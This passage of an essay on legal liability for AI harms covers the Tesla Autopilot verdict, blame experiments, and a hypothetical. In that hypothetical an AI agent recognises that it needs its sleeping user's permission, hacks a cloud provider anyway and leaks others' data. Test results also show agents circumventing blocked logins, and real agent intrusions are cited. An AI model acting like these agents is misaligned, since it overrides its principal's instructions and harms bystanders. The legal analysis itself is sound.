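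Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation before trial, but let the jury decide whether Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and whether it had failed to warn drivers adequately. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that one alleged design defect was that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not built for. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the victims argued that the car should also have had a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside its lane.

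In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Insurance Journal (2026) reports the damages against Tesla:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$242.6 million** |

Punitive damages punish a defendant and are added to compensation for the victim's loss. As is normal, the jury did not give reasons, so nobody can be sure which alleged defect persuaded it. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that the jury also heard about Tesla's exaggerated claims for Autopilot and suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash.

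### What the 67% did

The jury's division of fault hurt the victims more than the total award suggests, because Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only for its own share. The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's third of a total loss of about $129 million. McGee was responsible for the remaining $86 million or so, and the victims had already settled with him. If he could not pay anything close to that, they will never receive most of it. The punitive damages would more than cover the shortfall, but only if they survive the appeal.

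A driver who sues is in a much worse position. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who is 67% at fault recovers nothing. If McGee had been the one injured, he could have had to bear the whole loss, even if the jury still found Tesla's design defective and assigned the company the same share of fault. Tschider fears a similar outcome for insulin pump users.

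Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone was to blame. She refused in February 2026 and said the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). It appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending, and the court had apparently not ruled by early December.

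Business groups supporting Tesla object that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a company should not have to pay for offering some safety technology without other features that were not yet standard. The victims' own experts gave this argument some support by accepting that McGee could have been distracted by his phone and crashed even without Autopilot. The best reply is that he expected the system to protect him, and that Tesla had evidence he was misusing it. Tesla's own system had recorded his recklessness 23 times, which makes it harder to argue that the company could do nothing about it.

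The punitive damages look more vulnerable. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on such awards, argues that Florida allows them only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence close to manslaughter, proven by clear and convincing evidence. The victims tried the case entirely on strict liability claims, which need no proof of carelessness. A Florida appeals court had also rejected punitive damages against Tesla in 2025 in *Tesla v. Banner*, which the foundation considers very similar. The foundation wants the punitive award removed, or at least cut to match the compensation. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive award limited to three times the compensation. Tesla would owe about $85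 million in total if the punitive award matched the compensation, and about $170 million if it were three times as large.

Even at the lowest of these figures, Tesla would pay tens of millions of dollars for a crash that the jury thought was mostly the driver's fault. A retailer that has logs of a clerk approving refunds every four seconds, and does nothing about it, would be in a position quite like Tesla's.

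### How people assign blame in experiments

Unlike real cases, experiments can vary one fact at a time. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the human. The Florida jury also assigned less blame to the company than to the driver, although it was judging a company rather than a machine and had heard weeks of evidence.

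Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient when told how often the AI made mistakes. Agreeing with the AI therefore seems to give radiologists some legal protection, even when the AI is wrong. This goes against the simplest version of the scapegoat prediction and gives professionals a reason to defer to AI when they should not.

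*In the loop, out of sync*, a conference study at Utrecht, examines the situation closest to that of someone who approves an AI agent's actions. Participants read about a hospital's AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. They rated the moral responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

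In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorize each decision (in the loop), could step in when necessary (on the loop), or had no control once the system was running (out of the loop). A second experiment, with 520 people, used the same versions but also varied the quality of human control over the system. Control was good when the system responded to the reasons that the people responsible would think decisive and at least one person understood its abilities, limits and likely effects, and bad when neither was true.

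| Who was rated | Difference between "out of the loop" and the other two versions | Effect of good or bad control |
|---|---|---|
| **AI system** | Almost none | None detected |
| **Nurse** | Very large (*d* above 1.39) | None detected |
| **IT staff** | Medium to large (*d* above 0.73) | Small (about 2% of the variation) |
| **Hospital board** | Medium to large (*d* above 0.73) | Small (about 3% of the variation) |

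Here *d* is the gap between two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.39 means that a random person from the higher-rating group would give the nurse more responsibility than a random person from the other group about 84% of the time.

People blamed the nurse almost equally whether she authorized each decision or only monitored the system. A company therefore can't expect to protect an employee from public blame by having her monitor an AI agent instead of approving each action. When the hospital had set up the system badly (last column), people blamed the IT staff and the board somewhat more, but they did not blame the nurse any less. With 520 participants, the experiment would probably have detected a drop in the nurse's blame as large as the rise in the board's.

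This suggests that people can blame one party more without blaming another less. Proving that a retailer designed its approval step badly may help a shopper sue the retailer without improving the public's opinion of the clerk. But a jury that has to divide fault by percentage can assign more to the company only by assigning less to others, so the clerk may do better in court than in public opinion.

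These results warrant caution. The Utrecht participants read a short story and rated moral responsibility, which is not the same as legal liability. They did not see evidence, hear a defense lawyer or deliberate as a jury. Neither experiment separately varied whether the nurse had the time and information to catch the mistake, which matters most in judging whether it is fair to blame her. None of the three studies concerned someone who, like the retailer's manager, gives an AI agent a standing permission and is absent when it acts.

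### Careless people and helpless people

Vasquez and McGee were both careless, and each could have prevented a death by watching the road. Their cases show that people blame a careless human heavily even when a company made the carelessness more likely or more dangerous. Neither case is evidence for the more troubling part of Elish's argument, that people also blame humans who had no realistic chance to prevent the harm.

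There is less evidence about people who were not at fault, and it is mixed. The Therac-25 technicians largely escaped blame, but only after investigators had time to find the software error. The paralegal in *Ayinde* was cleared when the judges saw internal emails that would normally have stayed confidential. The facts helped the workers in both cases, but it took time or luck for them to come out, and an approver whose employer holds all the logs may not have either.

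Who gets blamed seems to depend as much on the form of blame as on the facts. Prosecutors charged individuals in Tempe and in the California case. In *Benavides*, most of the money came from the company, and in the Utrecht study the blame was shared. Humans therefore don't always take the blame alone. These examples suggest that companies often share in the payment but are seldom criminally punished, though two prosecutions are limited evidence even for that.

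These cases are also unrepresentative. Fortune (2025) notes that lawsuits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement, so the few that reach a jury are unusual. *Benavides* was especially unusual because the victims were bystanders, whom nobody could accuse of misusing Autopilot. A mistaken refund, which leaves a log entry, is also much less visible than a fatal crash with a video and an obvious person in the driver's seat. An employer can dismiss the clerk without anyone outside the company hearing about it. Cases where a company pays a customer back and doesn't blame its staff go unreported too.

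### What data would settle it

Researchers would need to start from incidents rather than famous cases and follow each one to its outcome. They would record whether the person who gave approval could have prevented the harm, whether that person was careless, and what happened to them and the company.

Insurers' files on closed claims would be the best source on payments, because they include routine cases. They could show how much insurers paid on behalf of the company and how much for an individual employee, and whether anyone tried to recover the money from the employee. Settlement agreements would show the same for uninsured losses, but many are confidential. Prosecutors' files would have to include the cases they declined, ideally with fuller reasons than Polk gave.

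Disciplinary records matter most for studying how approvers are blamed. Suppose researchers found 100 incidents in which the approver had a fair chance to stop the harm and 100 in which she had none. If employers and licensing bodies punished 60 approvers in the first group and five in the second, they would mostly be punishing people for their own mistakes, but if they punished 50 in the second group, they would mostly be punishing whoever had signed.

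## One incident judged under each rule

Nobody has collected those records yet, so the rules are hard to compare by their results. A hypothetical case makes comparison easier because the facts stay the same while the law changes. IMDA's working group devised a useful one for its May 2026 paper.

### Alice's midnight booking

Alice runs errands with a general-purpose AI assistant from company Y. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may act unexpectedly, and make users responsible for whatever it does. She gives the agent a link to a document that contains her phone number and card details and is stored on cloud provider Z's servers. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact.

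Alice tells the agent to sign up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It breaks into Z's servers, despite their industry-standard security. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and makes other people's documents public. Thieves use the data to steal some of those people's identities. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the break-in as a high-impact action that would normally require Alice's permission, but it goes ahead because she is asleep and the class might fill up.

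In the Hugging Face intrusion, which came to light two months later, OpenAI's system was also seeking information it needed for a task, as Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*.

### What the working group concluded

The group started from what each party controlled. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal actions, and could have disclosed how reliably the model asks for confirmation. Y could have tested the finished agent for the same faults and given users a way to oversee it. The company that supplied the browser tool was less open to blame, because the tool had correctly carried out the clicks the agent chose. The company might still have been at fault if the agent had gone through a website that was already known to be harmful and that the tool could have blocked.

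The group thought a reasonable user might monitor the agent and tell it to ask first. Alice had told it to ask first, but if the written reasoning is accurate, the agent understood her instruction and disregarded it, so better wording would not have helped. The group was unsure how much monitoring to expect, since a general-purpose agent could do something unexpected at any moment.

Z could lose part of its compensation if its own security had been careless. The group was unsure whether a company in Z's position should also guard specifically against AI agents, for example with tests that block automated visitors. The people whose data leaked controlled only where they kept their documents, so they could be claimants but not defendants.

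A negligence claim would face two main obstacles. First, the group doubts that Y owed strangers a duty of care, although one could reply that Y meant its product for wide use and that people expect such companies to fix security flaws. Second, a court might find the harm too remote, because a break-in is an extreme departure from booking a class.

Y's disclaimer would not by itself decide whether Y is liable, because Z and the other victims never agreed to it. The group thought it might still affect whether Y owed anyone a duty. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects disclaimers that shift all risk to users to face scrutiny, and thinks they may not hold up.

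The group accepted that the break-in might have happened even if everyone had taken reasonable care, but it could not agree on who should then bear the loss. It discussed a version of strict liability under which victims could claim from any of a defined set of companies, or from one designated company that would pay first and recover from the others. To address some members' worries about unlimited liability, the rule could include a cap, or apply only to high-risk uses or to victims within one or two steps of the agent. In *They can book trips and manage work projects*, Chesterman (2026), a member of the group, likewise writes that the harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control.

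The group also briefly considered whether agency law could make someone answer for the agent, but decided to concentrate on contract and tort.

### The same break-in at a company

Suppose the user is a company that has the agent book training courses for its staff. An operations manager signed the form approving the agent's deployment. The agent has the same instruction to ask first and breaks into Z's servers in the same way.

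In one version, the manager could have refused to sign, and she had an alert on her phone and a way to stop the agent. Y's test results showed that the agent had tried to get around a blocked login in 6 of 200 trials. She approved it for overnight use anyway, without limiting its access or arranging for anyone to watch the alerts.

In the other version, a director had already bought the agent and received the test results, but did not pass them on to the manager. On Friday afternoon, the manager got a form with a box marked "I have reviewed the risks" and instructions to return it by five o'clock. She had no way to stop the agent once it was running.

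An official record might not distinguish the two managers. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, is developing a registry of the AI agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). A registry that recorded only names would make the manager easier to find but not show whether she could have refused.

The table shows the likely outcomes if courts extended each rule to AI agents, assuming that Y and its suppliers count as a single developer and that the victims can claim for purely financial losses.

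| Rule | What decides the outcome | Alice's case | Manager with real power | Manager with a checkbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vicarious liability** | Whether the break-in was part of the agent's work | Alice pays, unless the rule covers only businesses | The company pays | The company pays |
| **Duty to supervise** | Whether the supervisor took reasonable steps | Probably nobody pays | The manager is liable, and the company answers for her | The company pays for its own poor supervision |
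| **Negligent entrustment** | Whether the person who granted access knew enough to refuse | Alice probably does not pay; the developer might | The manager is liable, and the company answers for her | The company pays, because the director knew |
| **Developer liability** | Whether the agent was defective or its developer careless | The developer pays | The developer pays | The developer pays |

### Where the manager's power matters

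Vicarious liability gives the same result for both managers because the agent was working for the company. It is less clear whether breaking into a server was part of that work. Lior would say it was, because the agent did it to finish the booking. A court using the English test might disagree, because the agent had a link to one document and no authority to enter the rest of Z's system. Alice could be worse off than the company because she would have to pay with her own money. Under Lim and Morgan's proposal, she would not be liable, because it covers only commercial settings.

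Under existing law, the victims could use vicarious liability only if a human had been careless. The manager with real power was careless, but the manager with only a checkbox may not have been. In that second case, the victims would have to show that the company itself was negligent in running such an empty approval process.

The duty to supervise distinguishes the managers most clearly. The manager with real power had an alert and a way to stop the agent, but did not arrange for anyone to use them. A court would still have to ask whether anyone could have stopped the agent in time. If the break-in took 40 minutes, a night supervisor could have prevented most of the harm, but if it took nine seconds, as the PocketOS deletion did, nobody could have. The manager with a checkbox could not have stopped it however long it took. Alice took a reasonable precaution, and it would be unreasonable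 to expect her to stay awake. A company that chooses to run an agent overnight can more fairly be expected to pay someone to watch it.

Under negligent entrustment, the manager with real power is liable because the test results showed her the same kind of behavior that caused the harm. The manager with a checkbox had no such warning and little control over the agent's access. Keeping test results from the people who sign might spare them liability, but it would not protect the employer, since the law would usually treat the employer as knowing what the director knew.

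Alice had only Y's general warning, which gives a user little guidance. A user today would have more specific advice. EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reports that on November 6 three government agencies told users not to give personal AI agents their card details, and said users may be liable for what agents do, depending on the circumstances. Someone who now did what Alice did would be ignoring that advice, but this would be weak evidence that they should have expected an attack on Z, because the advice is mainly meant to protect the user's own money and accounts. The agencies also recommend making the agent pause for approval before significant actions, which Alice tried to do.

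A developer's liability does not depend on who signed for the agent. An agent looks defective if it recognizes that it must ask before taking an action, then goes ahead because the user is asleep. The victims might still recover little under the EU directive, since most of their losses are purely financial. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

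### Dividing a $2 million loss

More than one of these claims can succeed at once, and a court may then have to divide the loss. The figures here are invented. Z and the other victims lose $2 million in total, and a jury puts 50% of the fault on the developer ($1 million), 35% on the company ($700,000) and 15% on the manager with real power ($300,000). The developer then goes bankrupt and pays nothing.

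Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victims lose the developer's $1 million. They can still collect the other $1 million from the company, which owes $700,000 for its own fault and the manager's $300,000 because she was doing her job. Even campaigners against joint liability tend to accept that an employer should owe its employee's share. ALEC's *Fair Share Act*, a model law from a group that promotes limits on lawsuits, would generally abolish joint and several liability but keep joint liability for employers who are vicariously liable.

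Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the full $2 million from any defendant. They would choose the company, since the manager is unlikely to have the money. The law firm Kennedys explains the usual justification, which is that leaving an innocent victim unpaid is more unfair than burdening a defendant who was only slightly at fault. The company could object that it is paying $1 million for the mistakes of the developer, which is bankrupt and can't cover its own share.

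American states differ on this. White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability By State* lists Alaska and Arizona as using several liability and Alabama as using joint and several liability. It lists Connecticut as generally using several liability, with an exception when a defendant's share is uncollectible, and California as keeping joint liability for economic losses, which is what Z and the other victims suffered. The company would therefore owe $1 million in Arizona and $2 million in California for the same break-in.

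A defendant that has paid more than its share can bring a contribution claim against the others. The company's claim against the bankrupt developer is worthless, but it could claim against the manager. If the company has to absorb the developer's share, the final bill is $1.7 million for the company and $300,000 for the manager. Some systems instead spread a missing share among the remaining parties according to their fault. Brewer describes this feature of the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute, in *Where Is the Principle of Fairness*. If a court treated the company and the manager as separate parties, their 35-to-15 fault ratio would leave the company with 70% of the whole loss, or $1.4 million, and the manager with 30%, or $600,000. That is twice what she would owe if the developer were solvent.

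Zavos argues that California's rules should also make a plaintiff who was partly at fault share the missing amount. On that view, Z would lose more if its security had been poor.

The company can also lose its contribution claim by settling early. MWL's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws* (2018) notes that most states do not allow a settling party to claim contribution from another wrongdoer if the settlement leaves that wrongdoer liable to the victim. The company should therefore make sure that any settlement with Z also ends Z's claim against the developer, in case there is money to recover in the bankruptcy.

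If the manager had only a checkbox and no power to refuse, a jury might shift her 15% of the fault to the company. The company would then be 50% at fault, but it would still owe $1 million under several liability or $2 million under joint and several liability, and the victims would collect the same amount as before. The manager's power to refuse therefore mainly affects whether the company can seek reimbursement from her.

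### Whether the company can send the manager a bill

English law allows an employer to recover damages it has paid from the employee whose carelessness caused the injury. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage*, a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked with him. The father won £1,600 from their employer. The employer's insurers paid, then sued the son in the employer's name without asking it. The House of Lords held that the son had broken a duty in his employment contract to take care, and by three votes to two it refused to read into the contract a promise that the employer's insurance would protect him. LawTeacher's *Lister v Romford Ice*, updated in March 2026, still describes the case as good law.

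Employers seldom used this right, at least in the 1950s. A government committee asked employers, unions and insurers for examples and found very few, according to its report *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (1959), which the Ministry of Labour and National Service published. In one, a court ordered a crane driver to repay £110 at £1 a month, which would have taken more than nine years. The committee thought employers had little to gain, because suing staff would damage relations at work and employers had usually already dismissed anyone responsible for serious misconduct. Many insurers had also agreed not to sue employees without the employer's consent, but the agreement covered only injuries to fellow employees, so it would not have protected someone whose mistake harmed an outsider like Z.

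The operations manager might argue that judging AI agents was never part of her job. A similar argument partly succeeded in *Harvey v O'Dell* (1958), in which a storekeeper caused an accident while carrying a colleague on his own motorcycle. The judge held that a storekeeper had not implicitly promised to compensate his employer for bad driving, but ordered the storekeeper's estate to reimburse the employer in full under the statute on contribution between wrongdoers. The employer apparently wanted to reach the storekeeper's insurers. A manager without insurance for this kind of claim would have to pay it herself.

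California largely reverses the English position. *Section 2802* of the California Labor Code (2023) requires an employer to indemnify an employee for necessary losses that directly result from doing her job or obeying the employer's directions. The employer must do so even if the directions were unlawful, unless she believed they were unlawful when she obeyed them. The law firm Littler reports that a California court read "indemnify" as generally including the employee's legal fees when someone sues her. *Section 2800* also requires employers to cover an employee's losses caused by their own lack of ordinary care.

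These rules strongly favor the manager with a checkbox. She signed because her employer told her to, and the company had carelessly withheld the test results. If Z sued her, the company would probably have to pay both the damages and her legal fees.

The manager with real power is less protected, because *Section 2865* makes an employee liable to her employer for damage caused by "a culpable degree of negligence". The company would argue that she approved overnight use after reading that the agent had tried to get around blocked logins. She could reply that the company's share of the fault was more than twice hers. The section does not define a culpable degree, so she might owe the company $300,000 or nothing.

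Alice has no employer to indemnify her. If a jury put 5% of the fault on her and 95% on a developer that could not pay, she would owe $100,000 in Arizona and up to $2 million in California.
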